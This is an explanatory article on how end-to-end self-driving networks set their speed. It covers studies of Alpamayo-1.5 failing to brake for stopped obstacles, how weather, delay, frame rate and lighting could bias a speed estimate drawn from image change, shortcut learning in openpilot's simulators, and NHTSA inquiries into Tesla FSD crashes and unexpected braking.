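Stopping from 5 metres per second within 12 metres takes gentle braking of about 1 m/s². In these runs, the model was still replanning at points where a stop would have needed only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so a stricter test used a car that was already in the recording. In one version this car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It drove about 2 metres per second slower than when the other car drove on, but this response was too weak to prevent a collision in 13 of the scenes. There were no collisions when the other car drove on.

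#### Which input controls the speed?

Cercola and colleagues compared the influence of each input by removing one at a time from 120 real driving clips. They measured how far the average planned path moved along the direction of travel and sideways. Removing ego history moved the path roughly ten times as far along the direction of travel as blanking the cameras did. In a second sample of 120 unusual situations, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. Most of this gap disappeared for sideways movement, so vision had relatively more influence on steering.

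The twelvefold ratio is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears. Without ego history, the model doesn't receive the car's speed, and a speed error affects the whole plan. If the car travels at 10 metres per second and the plan is based on 5, the end of a 6.4-second plan is 32 metres off. Blanking the cameras on a clear road may add much less error, because the correct plan there is often to continue at the same speed. Even a planner that braked perfectly for obstacles could therefore show a large ratio on ordinary clips.

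The same caution applies to 273 real scenes with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead. The length of the planned path correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to the object (0.009). However, most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a careful human driver would also have continued past them. The evidence of a fault comes from the scenes with obstacles in the lane.

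The model's written reasoning had little effect on its speed. Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned paths became 0.41 metres longer on average. The rotation also changed the image, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. However, swapping the reasoning text in the 120 real clips shifted the path longitudinally less than any other change did.

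### Steering the path generator towards a stop

These tests leave open the possibility that the path generator could not produce a safe stop. Alpamayo-1.5 generates paths by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and, in a series of small steps, moves them towards a plausible path. Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step without changing the model's weights:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt v_θ(x_k, t_k; c) − η_k ∇E(x_k; s)

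Here x_k is the unfinished path after k steps, v_θ is the direction in which the model would normally move it, given the inputs c, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty, which the researchers call an energy, and s is the information about the obstacle. The gradient ∇E points in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, so subtracting it moves the path towards a lower penalty. η_k sets the strength of this correction.

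Most of the braking comes from a term in E that penalises a path for extending beyond a safe stopping point:

d_safe = max(d − ℓ − L − b, 1)

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half the obstacle's length, L allows for the front of the car and b is a safety margin, all in metres. Suppose that an obstacle 4.6 metres long is centred 20 metres ahead, the allowance for the car is 4 metres and the margin is 1 metre. The path should then end within 12.7 metres. If an unfinished path reaches 25 metres, the correction shortens it at each step. This adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning time of 2.3 seconds.

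With the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of paths entering the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures occurred at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop. In closed-loop tests, collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to none. The generator could therefore produce safe stops, but the model's own processing of the scene often did not lead it to. The 14.5% also roughly indicates how many of the original failures braking could not have prevented.

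In the 273 real scenes, guidance also raised the correlation between path length and distance to the object from 0.009 to 0.678, and lowered the correlation between path length and speed from 0.645 to 0.177. This reversal is partly due to the penalty itself, which depends on the distance to the object. Since these objects required no braking, the reversal also means that the guided car would have stopped for parked vehicles it should have passed.

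The closed-loop test had the same limitation. The researchers kept the guidance on throughout and gave it the obstacle's exact position. The car stopped very early, leaving a median gap of 18 metres.

A practical version would have to detect when to brake. Cercola and colleagues trained small add-on networks to read the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's internal representation of the images. At the new CARLA sites, the add-on that kept the most information about where things were in the image cut the share of paths entering the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% with exact positions. This add-on did not shorten the paths on empty roads.

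The detector in a simpler version did not transfer to the simulator built from real recordings. Retraining the add-on networks there helped them find vehicles, but they distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. This weakens the claim that perception was not the problem. In the closed-loop tests, the model may have represented the car ahead without clearly representing that it had stopped, or it may have represented the stop in a form that the add-on networks did not detect.

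#### How far the finding extends

In the study by Cercola and colleagues, every obstacle that required braking was either computer-generated or a reconstructed vehicle that the researchers had moved or stopped. They had to create these situations because recordings rarely contain them. In nuScenes, they found only a handful of frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed. They present their figures as measurements of how the model responds to obstacles, not as estimates of how often it would crash on real roads.

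This rarity could also help explain the fault. By the time a human driver is close to an obstacle, the ego history usually shows the car already slowing, so a network can learn to continue the braking without learning what caused it. That would be a form of causal confusion, but the study did not retrain the model to test this explanation.

Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, a model that chooses between driving decisions such as "decelerate" and "stop". It chose one of these two in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle, even though its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input did alter how often it braked. The fault is therefore not unique to Alpamayo-1.5, although the two models differ in too many ways to establish a shared cause.

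### Do images or ego history matter more?

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning in driving models, reports a different ranking for Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with five false accounts, including one that called for an emergency stop and another for a left turn. None measurably changed the path, even when the researchers also hid the images and the ego history.

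Next, they removed the reasoning entirely. The path stayed the same when the model still had both images and ego history. It changed somewhat without ego history and a great deal, both along the road and sideways, without images. In this scene, vision therefore mattered more than ego history, whereas Cercola and colleagues found the opposite for longitudinal control.

The two results measure different things. Chembu and colleagues judged by eye how far the whole path departed from the recorded one in a single scene. Cercola and colleagues averaged over 120 clips and measured the two directions separately. The studies also hid images in different ways, and a model can react differently to a blank image than to a missing one. On the question of speed, Cercola and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it uses a larger sample and separates the directions. It would still be wrong to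 conclude that Alpamayo-1.5 sets its speed without using the images.

Both studies found that the written reasoning had little influence on the path. Song and colleagues found the same when they replaced their agent's stated driving decision with an incompatible one and its score barely changed. A sensible explanation from such a model is therefore not evidence that the explanation determined its speed. Across the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested, accuracy on questions about causes in the scene was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting the driver's path.

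Another test described changes to a scene in words, such as a light turning red, and asked each model for a new path. Alpamayo-1.5 gave essentially the same path in 34% of these tests, and another model, Orion, in 98.7%. However, the images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied more on the images than the text would also have kept its path. The results are evidence that language has a weak influence, but they provide little evidence about the influence of vision.

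### How much does this resemble the 2018 split?

The 2018 network's steering depended on the direction of image motion, while its throttle seemed to need only a rough measure of how much the image was changing. In Alpamayo-1.5, vision influences the lateral plan more than the longitudinal one, which depends mainly on ego history. In both models, speed control relies heavily on a signal of the car's current speed.

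The two studies' results may have the same cause. A car's current speed is a good guide to its speed over the next few seconds, but its current turning rate is a poorer guide to the road beyond the next bend, so the model has to get that information from the images. Behavioural cloning would then encourage the model to use the images more for steering than for speed. Neither study tested this explanation.

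The resemblance does not show that Alpamayo-1.5 uses pixel variance or anything like it. The 2018 network had no speed input and inferred speed from its cameras, so a change in contrast could in principle distort its speed estimate. Alpamayo-1.5 receives its past motion as numbers, which fog does not alter. Its fault appeared when an obstacle required it to slow down. The 2018 experiment used only clips of steady driving, so it did not test that situation.

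The split between steering and speed is not universal either, because ego history can also override the images in steering. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the ego history in two of their agents, so that a past drift to the left became one to the right. Both agents reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvres, although the images had not changed. One agent's written reasoning still described the correct direction in every case the researchers checked.

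Among these models, VaVAM is the most similar to the 2018 network. It plans a path from video and does not receive ego status. When Cercola and colleagues replaced a real clip with a single repeated frame, VaVAM's planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle. This would be expected if VaVAM inferred its speed from changes between frames, since a still picture would then indicate that the car was hardly moving. Repeating a frame removes both optical flow and pixel variance, so this test can't determine which of the two the model uses. Shuffling the frames of a real clip, as Yellapragada and colleagues did, would help distinguish them.

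## What happens when speed, weather, lighting or the camera change?

Most changes in conditions should shift a speed estimate based on pixel variance in a predictable direction. A hypothetical "variance reader" measures how much each pixel's brightness varies over a ten-frame clip and converts the standard deviation into a speed, using a calibration from ordinary daytime driving. The formulas for pixel variance predict the following errors in its speed estimates.

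| Change | Predicted reading while moving | Predicted reading while stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Faster driving than usual | Too low once the cue saturates | – |
| Delay | Too high when braking, too low when accelerating | Too high just after stopping |
| Higher frame rate | Too low | Correct |
| Skipped frames | Too high | Correct |
| Fog | Too low | Correct |
| Darkness | Too low | Too high, from camera noise |
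| Rain and wipers | Either | Too high |
| Flashing lights | Too high | Too high |
| Camera vibration | Too high | Too high |
| Bare road surface | Too low | Correct |
| Neighbouring traffic | Either | Too high |

Whether the car then speeds up or slows down depends on how its throttle responds to apparent speed, as in the earlier feedback model. Tests of real driving systems seldom record the speed error itself. They mostly report how far the planned path is from the human driver's, or how often it leads to a collision. Many of the planners also receive the car's measured speed.

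### Unfamiliar speeds

A variance reader should handle a modest increase in speed, but as the cue saturates, it should increasingly underestimate the true speed.

In *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) measured how much more the image changed between frames when a one-tenth-scale car drove faster. The car averaged 24.25 seconds per lap of a 17-metre track in the slow recordings and 14.85 seconds in the fast ones, or about 0.70 and 1.14 metres per second. The mean squared difference between the pixels of successive frames rose from 22.4 to 38.2. For a two-frame clip, pixel variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so the standard deviation rose by 31% while the speed rose by 63%. An estimator calibrated on the slow laps that assumed speed was proportional to this standard deviation would put the fast laps at 0.92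 metres per second.

Saturation would explain this shortfall, but so would camera noise, which adds the same amount at both speeds. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale would account for the entire shortfall.

#### Slow and fast steering networks

The experiment was mainly meant to test whether steering networks can drive at speeds missing from their training data. Testers often run a new network slowly for safety, and Tampuu's group had tested a full-sized car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the human driver's speed.

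The researchers trained a "teacher" network to steer at various speeds, then used it to record both datasets so that a human driver's rushed steering at high speed wouldn't create an artificial difference between them. They trained some networks to steer from a single frame and others from three successive frames, at 20 frames per second. These results come from the journal version, *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance of End-to-End Self-Driving* (2024). The errors are average differences from the teacher's steering on recorded data.

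| Network | Training speed | Error, slow data | Error, fast data | Collisions, slow driving | Collisions, fast driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Slow | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| Single-frame | Fast | 0.0266 | 0.0237 | 16 | 2 |
| Three-frame | Slow | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
| Three-frame | Fast | 0.0614 | 0.0612 | 19 | 8 |

Every network drove better at its training speed, and the networks trained on fast laps failed at driving slowly, even though that seems easier. The journal version reports total collisions over ten laps. *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (Roosild, 2022), the master's thesis behind this part of the study, reports the same totals over two ten-lap trials and counts only collisions after which the car could not continue. The number of collisions per lap is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, but this does not affect the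 comparison between speeds.

#### A change in the input or in the correct output?

Two things change when a car goes faster. Successive frames differ more, which is a change in the input. The right steering command for a given view also changes, because a command takes time to have an effect. To turn at the right place, the car has to start steering

delay × speed

metres before it. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, for example, the slow car has to steer 14 centimetres before the bend and the fast car 23 centimetres before it. The faster car also has to steer more sharply to overcome its momentum.

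Single frames look almost the same at both speeds, apart from slight blur in turns, so the single-frame networks failed mainly because the correct output had changed. Those trained on fast laps turned too early when driving slowly and hit the inside wall, while those trained on slow laps turned too late when driving fast and hit the outside wall.

The three-frame networks faced both changes. To isolate the change in input, Tampuu and colleagues made artificially fast clips by skipping every other frame of the slow recordings, which left the individual images unchanged. They then measured the average distance between each clip's activity in the network's second-to-last layer and that of the five most similar training examples. The artificially fast clips were further from the training data than the ordinary slow ones for every network and distance measure.

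Real fast clips had a similar effect. For networks trained on slow laps, the average distance was 0.81 for new slow clips and 1.82 for fast ones. For networks trained on fast laps, it was 0.81 for new fast clips and 1.21 for slow ones. So an unfamiliar amount of image change affects the late layers of a network, but these distances don't show how many of the collisions it caused.

These networks only steered, while a person adjusted the throttle to keep lap times steady, so the experiments do not test whether a network would set the wrong speed. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if the recordings pair each type of road with one speed, a steering network gains nothing by estimating speed. This helps explain why giving the networks several frames did not make them adapt. A network that also controls the throttle benefits more from estimating speed. But if engineers cap its throttle output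 for safety, the car may still receive steering commands meant for a higher speed.

### Delay

Delay does not change the images, so a variance reader should give the correct speed for an earlier moment. If a car is braking at 6 metres per second squared and the reading is half a second old, the reading will be 3 metres per second too high. The clip adds to this error because it spans a third of a second, so the reading reflects the speed about a sixth of a second before the clip ends.

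Tampuu and colleagues tested how delay affects steering, using single-frame networks trained on a skilled human's laps of about 8.3 seconds. Computing a command took 24 milliseconds, and they added further delay in steps of 25 milliseconds. To compensate, they trained some networks on shifted labels, pairing the image from time t with the steering command from time t + shift. Such a network learns to predict the command the car will need when the computation ends. The table gives the fastest average lap, in seconds, that each network could drive reliably. A dash means the network could not complete a lap without a collision at any speed.

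| Computing time | No shift | 50 ms shift | 100 ms shift | 150 ms shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| 49 ms | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | – |
| 74 ms | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.5 | – |
| 99 ms | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 124 ms | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

Without a shift, the network could no longer drive at the human's pace once computing took 74 milliseconds, but with a 150-millisecond shift it still could at 124 milliseconds. Too large a shift made the car steer too early, and a 200-millisecond shift failed in every condition. Longer computing times also meant fewer decisions per second, so the experiment does not separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones.

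In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), end-to-end networks completed at least 91.65% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8.35% with 200. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline on Bench2Drive for a planner designed for fast responses. The planner's driving score was 75.62 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.24 with 500 and 11.32 with 1,000. The two studies used different networks and routes, so they do not establish a common safe limit for delay.

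Delays of this size occur in practice. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on a real vehicle, the planner DriveVA took a median of 1.50 seconds from input to published plan, and that every plan from Alpamayo-1.5 missed a 1.2-second deadline. Both planners output paths, which stay usable for longer than a single steering command if the controller corrects for the distance the car has travelled in the meantime.

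*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that the closed-loop score of the UniAD planner stopped improving at about 20 to 24 frames per second. At the same average frame rate, the planner scored clearly lower when processing times were uneven than when they were regular.

### Frame rate and dropped frames

Suppose an engineer replaces a camera that records 30 frames per second with one that records 60, but the network still takes ten frames. The clip now spans a sixth of a second instead of a third. For small movements, the standard deviation is proportional to the clip's length, so the reading halves. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would appear to travel at 10.

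A network that used optical flow in pixels per frame would make the same error, because everything moves half as far between frames. If the resolution changes so that the same view is twice as many pixels across, the flow in pixels doubles. The pixel variance stays about the same, because the spatial frequency halves, which offsets the faster image motion.

Dropped frames can make the speed reading too high or too low. If the camera loses every second frame and the network still collects ten new ones, the clip spans twice the time and the reading doubles. If the camera freezes and the software repeats the last frame, the reading falls. For the earlier pixel, which brightened by 6 per frame and had a variance of 297, a freeze after the fifth frame reduces the variance to 72 and the apparent speed to 49% of its true value. After ten repeated frames, the car appears to have stopped.

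The 2018 experiment is the most direct measurement of how throttle responds to frame rate. Yellapragada and colleagues kept every third frame of a clip, so the network received what a camera at 10 frames per second would have recorded, and the throttle rose.

Other tests of camera timing had different outcomes. *FlowAD* (2026) sometimes gave its planner an input frame up to two steps old and found the planner more robust than another, SparseDrive, but this test measured overall planning rather than speed. In *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an object detector trained at a fixed frame rate lost 14.8% of its accuracy score when the interval between frames changed.

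A third study, *ADPerf* (2025), examined object tracking in a system with separate modules. It found that dropped frames made the tracking module treat some obstacles as gone. When those obstacles reappeared, the system had no record of their past positions and predicted their paths poorly. It then replanned so often that the car stopped. A variance reader might also stop the car after a camera freeze, so the cause could not be identified from the stop alone.

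### Fog and darkness

Fog lowers contrast, so a network that judges speed from the variance in brightness should underestimate it. In the earlier idealised calculation, the estimate for a car travelling at 50 km/h was about 27 km/h when visibility was 100 metres. Darkness has a similar effect if the camera does not compensate. If every brightness value falls to 40% of its original level, so does the standard deviation, and the estimate at 50 km/h drops to 20 km/h.

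Camera noise complicates the prediction for darkness. Suppose that 50 km/h produces a standard deviation of 15 by day. At night, the road's contribution falls to 6, and camera noise adds a standard deviation of 10. Variances add, so the total is √(36 + 100), or about 11.7, which corresponds to 39 km/h. In a parked car, the noise alone would correspond to 33 km/h, so a speed estimate based on the standard deviation would barely distinguish driving from standing still.

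*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with ten billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded driving clips with artificial fog, noise and changes in brightness. The model plans 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. On the original images, the planned positions were on average 2.00 metres from the positions the car actually reached. Dimming the images to 40% raised the error to 2.06 metres, and fog with about 100 metres of visibility raised it to 2.09 metres.

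A planner that set its speed from raw pixel variance would have done much worse than Alpamayo R1 did in the dimmed images. A 6.4-second path covers 89 metres at 50 km/h but only 36 at an apparent 20 km/h, so the planned positions would be about 27 metres off on average. Alpamayo R1 therefore does not appear to set its speed this way. It receives its past motion as numbers, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that this helps keep its path steady when the images get worse. The result does not show that a network that has to infer its speed from its cameras would be as steady.

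Other planners also lose accuracy in poor light. In *RoCA* (2025), which proposes a way to adapt planners to new conditions, a version of SparseDrive had an average path error of 0.577 metres in low light, and 0.145% of its planned paths led to a collision. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses an image generator to change the appearance of driving scenes while leaving their geometry almost untouched. The correct path stays the same, so any change in the plan comes from the altered images. The end-to-end planners it tested were fragile, but the benchmark does not show which cue misled them.

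### Rain, snow and wipers

When the car is moving, rain can raise or lower the motion estimate of a network that relies on pixel variance, because haze lowers contrast while drops and wipers add variance. When the car is standing still, only the drops and wipers matter, so the estimate should be too high. If a wiper darkens a pixel from 100 to 20 in one frame out of ten, the pixel's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 80², or 576. The earlier striped pattern had to move about 12 pixels to produce as much. Falling snow would also add variance, while snow on the ground would hide the texture of the road.

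Several studies use nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with 27 kinds of artificial image damage at five levels of severity. For three planners, *DIVER* (2025) gives the percentage of planned paths that led to a collision.

| Planner | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| DIVER | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

DIVER's figure in clear images was 0.05%, so fog roughly quadrupled it. Snow did the least harm to all three planners. By contrast, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that, across six models at the highest severity, snow degraded planning more than fog or brightness changes did. The collision rate of the planner in *GraphWorld* (2026) stayed between 0.16% and 0.17% in all three kinds of weather. The ranking of weather conditions evidently depends on the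 planner and the test.

Sensors other than cameras may help in rain and fog. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a planner with several kinds of sensor input had an average path error of 0.40 metres in moderate rain, compared with 0.53 metres for its camera-only version. In moderate fog, the errors were 0.41 and 0.56 metres.

All these tests were open-loop, and most nuScenes scenes require little more than continuing straight ahead, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that a planner would choose the right speed in a storm. The tests also do not cover a car waiting at a junction with its wipers running, which is the case where the predicted error of a variance reader is clearest.

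### Flashing lights

Flashing light should make a network that infers speed from pixel variance overestimate speed, and the error may pulse. Emergency lights can flash about 1.3 times per second, so a clip lasting a third of a second covers less than half a cycle. If the brightness follows a sine wave of amplitude 10, the standard deviation of an illuminated pixel is about 6.5 when the clip is centered on a steep part of the wave and 2.4 when it is centered on a peak or trough. The network's speed estimate for a stationary car would therefore rise and fall twice per flash, or 2.6 times per second.

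In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested a different effect of emergency lights, the effect on object detection. They filmed a car with flashing lights using the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four widely used object detectors on the footage. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and a driving system typically ignores objects that score below some threshold. In the Tesla footage, one detector's score for the car was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

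The detection confidence scores in a recording with blue lights rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the lights. The effect was worst in the dark. Software that follows objects from frame to frame did not make up for the missed detections.

The detectors worked on one frame at a time, so variation between frames cannot have directly caused their errors. Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to flare, which changes the car's colours in the image. They had no access to Tesla's detector and did not measure any car's speed. They showed that emergency lights can hide a vehicle from a detector, which might keep a car from slowing down even if its speed reading is perfect.

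### Camera vibration

Vibration should raise the reading, most noticeably at low speed. In the earlier example, shaking the striped pattern gave a variance of about 55 in a parked car. If the car is moving at 6 pixels per clip, which gives a variance of 211, the same shaking raises the variance to about 266 and makes the reading only 12% too high. Shaking adds almost nothing once the cue has saturated.

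If the camera shakes during an exposure, however, the image blurs and loses fine texture, which lowers the reading. *RoCA* found that motion blur harmed SparseDrive more than low light did. With blur, SparseDrive's average path error was 0.729 metres, and 0.369% of its paths led to a collision. *FlowAD* tested a related fault by changing the camera's assumed position and lens properties by up to 5%. Neither study shook the camera from frame to frame, as a loose mount would.

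### Bare roads and neighbouring traffic

A network that estimates speed from variance should underestimate it on smooth tarmac, as in the earlier comparison with gravel. Trees and buildings may keep the variance across the whole image closer to normal, so the error should be largest on roads with empty surroundings. The weather and lighting tests change the whole image, so they do not isolate this effect.

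Other vehicles can distort the apparent speed even in perfect weather. Suppose a car waits at a red light while a passing lorry fills 30% of the camera's view. If the lorry gives those pixels the striped pattern's maximum variance of 800, and the rest of the image is still, the average variance is 240. If the striped pattern filled the whole view, it would have to move more than 6 pixels to produce the same average. A network that applies more throttle at higher apparent speed might then start to creep forward.

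The opposite error can occur on a motorway. A vehicle in the next lane travelling at the same speed as the car hardly moves in the image. It hides part of the moving background, which lowers the reading.

Optical flow would help distinguish passing traffic from the car's own motion, because a passing lorry moves across one side of the view, while forward travel makes the whole image spread outwards. It would not remove the problem, since people on a stationary train can feel it move when the train alongside departs. None of the planner tests above isolates passing traffic, so these predictions remain untested in those planners.

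### How an average hides an error in one direction

A variance reader's errors have a direction, but standard robustness scores ignore it. Let eᵢ be how far a planned path ends beyond the correct stopping point in clip i, with a negative value if it ends short. The average size of the error and the average signed error over N clips are

(1/N) Σ |eᵢ| and (1/N) Σ eᵢ

Suppose every path ends 1 metre short in clear weather and 1.8 metres further forward than that in fog. The paths in fog then overshoot by 0.8 metres. The average size of the error falls from 1 to 0.8 metres, so the planner appears more accurate in fog, although it now drives past the point where it should stop. The problem is visible in the signed error, which changes from −1 to +0.8 metres.

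Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that heavy fog raised the average error of Alpamayo R1 by only 0.09 metres, but shifted the planned path by more than 5 metres on their measure in 47.3% of clips. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 planned positions. A shift of 0.63 metres at every position is enough to exceed 5 metres, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the paths ended up 5 metres away. Still, many paths changed noticeably. The average error barely rose because some shifts brought the path closer to the recorded one and others took it further away.

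Averaging over different kinds of driving also hides how much the error rose in some of them. Under the worst disturbance for each, it rose by 0.36 metres in clips with stop signals and 0.34 metres in clips where the car followed another vehicle. In both situations, the right speed depends on what the cameras show. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not report whether the planned paths became too long or too short, so their results cannot show whether fog made the model drive too fast.

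Even a signed average of speed errors can mislead if it mixes conditions. If a variance reader overestimates speed by 10 km/h in rain at a junction and underestimates it by 10 km/h in fog on an open road, its average signed error is zero. To find the fault, testers would have to report the signed error separately for each condition, and separately for moving and stationary cars.

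## Has this reliance been shown in vehicles on public roads?

No known public record attributes a crash or other road incident to a driving network's reliance on pixel variance. The closest evidence comes from comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. comma.ai has described speed-control faults and shortcuts in its own networks, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla cars that crashed in poor visibility or braked for no apparent reason. Neither source identifies the cue that set a car's speed.

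### Speed control in openpilot

openpilot runs on a device that owners add to their cars, and it steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. When Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, examined an earlier version, the network's structure and image processing were public but most of the training data and the training software were not. Outsiders could therefore test how the network responded to an image, but not which coincidences it had learned from.

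comma.ai released end-to-end speed control in November 2022 as an option, which its head of autonomy described as still experimental in Schäfer's *Autonomy* (2024). In this "Experimental mode", according to comma.ai's *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022), the car drives at the speed that the network predicts a human would choose. It slows for bends and stops at red lights, and the driver's cruise-control setting is only an upper limit. A separate policy for following the vehicle ahead stays active. The default mode still used a conventional policy of this kind in comma.ai's *openpilot 0.10* (2025).

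The driving network in comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* (2026) uses two seconds of camera history at five frames per second. The company's description does not list the car's measured speed among the network's inputs. If the network doesn't receive it, it has to infer speed from the images, and would then resemble the 2018 network more than Alpamayo-1.5 does.

The network's history also contains ten frames, but they span two seconds, six times as long as the ten in the 2018 experiment. Pixel variance depends on speed multiplied by time, so across all ten frames it would level off at about a sixth of the speed at which it would in that experiment, which makes it a poor guide to motorway speeds. The network could still use the change between neighbouring frames, which are 0.2 seconds apart.

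#### Shortcuts from simulated images

comma.ai has found shortcuts in its networks, though not this one. Earlier versions trained in a simulator that estimated the depth of each part of a recorded image and redrew the scene from a new position. As in PilotNet's simulator, some flaws in the redrawn images depended on how far the car had moved from the recorded path. Networks used these flaws to predict the correct action, a behaviour that comma.ai's *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), a companion post to a research paper, calls "cheating or shortcut learning".

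One of comma.ai's remedies was an information bottleneck, which adds random noise to the numbers that summarise each image. If there are n numbers and the signal is S times as strong as the noise, the most information that can pass is

C = (n/2) log₂(1 + S) bits

With 512 numbers, for example, a ratio of about 5.65 gives 700 bits, roughly the limit that comma.ai chose for each frame. The limit is meant to leave enough capacity for information about the road but not for the flaws.

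A bottleneck would not necessarily remove pixel variance, because a speed estimate between 0 and 50 metres per second, in steps of 0.05, needs only about 10 of its 700 bits. Unlike the simulator's flaws, pixel variance is also present in real recordings and can help predict what the driver did.

*openpilot 0.11* replaced its simulator with a world model, a network trained on recorded driving that generates the next images after each action. comma.ai argues that the driving network won't learn to exploit flaws in the simulation as long as it is smaller than the world model. The argument is not conclusive, because even a small network can learn a simple, regular flaw. It also applies only to simulation artefacts, not to misleading cues in real images.

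#### Failure to settle at a suitable speed

The most relevant fault, acknowledged in *openpilot 0.11*, was that earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway. comma.ai blames the old simulator, which could show only small departures from the recorded speed. According to the companion post, the simulator's usual range was less than 4 metres from the recorded position. If the human drove at 25 metres per second and the simulated car at 30, the car would leave that range after 0.8 seconds. The network therefore saw few examples of a car correcting a large speed error.

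Comma.ai tested the new version by starting it at several speeds on a simulated empty highway and letting its speed settle. The company reports that the new network chose a suitable speed much more confidently than its predecessors.

The old fault resembles the earlier feedback model in which the car had no particular speed to return to. But a network that read its speed perfectly could have the same fault if it had only learned to keep its current speed. In this test, comma.ai varied the starting speed but not the road's contrast, so the result does not show whether the network's speed depended on image change.

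The road evidence for the world-model approach is also limited. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the network steered and conventional cruise control set the speed.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a supervising driver. The inquiry began with four crashes and had grown to nine, one of them fatal, when NHTSA closed its first stage on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA moved the case to the next stage, an Engineering Analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage (NHTSA, 2026).

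The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare, dust or other material in the air, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

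Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the count may be too low.

Failing to detect a vehicle ahead is enough to explain why a car did not slow down, even if FSD measured the car's own speed exactly. In a motion-cue failure, the logs should show that the system detected the vehicle but misjudged its speed. For example, a car closing at 15 metres per second on a slower vehicle 60 metres ahead has four seconds before they meet. If fog makes the system estimate the closing speed at 8 metres per second, it will calculate 7.5 seconds and may brake too late.

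NHTSA has asked Tesla about this possibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, it asked how accurately FSD measures relative velocity in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how performance should differ from that in ideal conditions. The answers, due by 12 August 2026, could show whether poor visibility distorts speed estimates, but an average accuracy figure would not establish what happened in any one crash.

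Driver inattention may also help explain why the crashes were not prevented, but it would not explain why FSD failed to brake. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also questions public posts by Tesla and its chief executive, including a claim that FSD can operate in all conditions.

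### Unexpected braking

An earlier inquiry concerned the opposite problem, cars that slowed when they should have kept going. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening document, lists 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, while the closing document gives 314 for the same date. The inquiry covered Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot and FSD.

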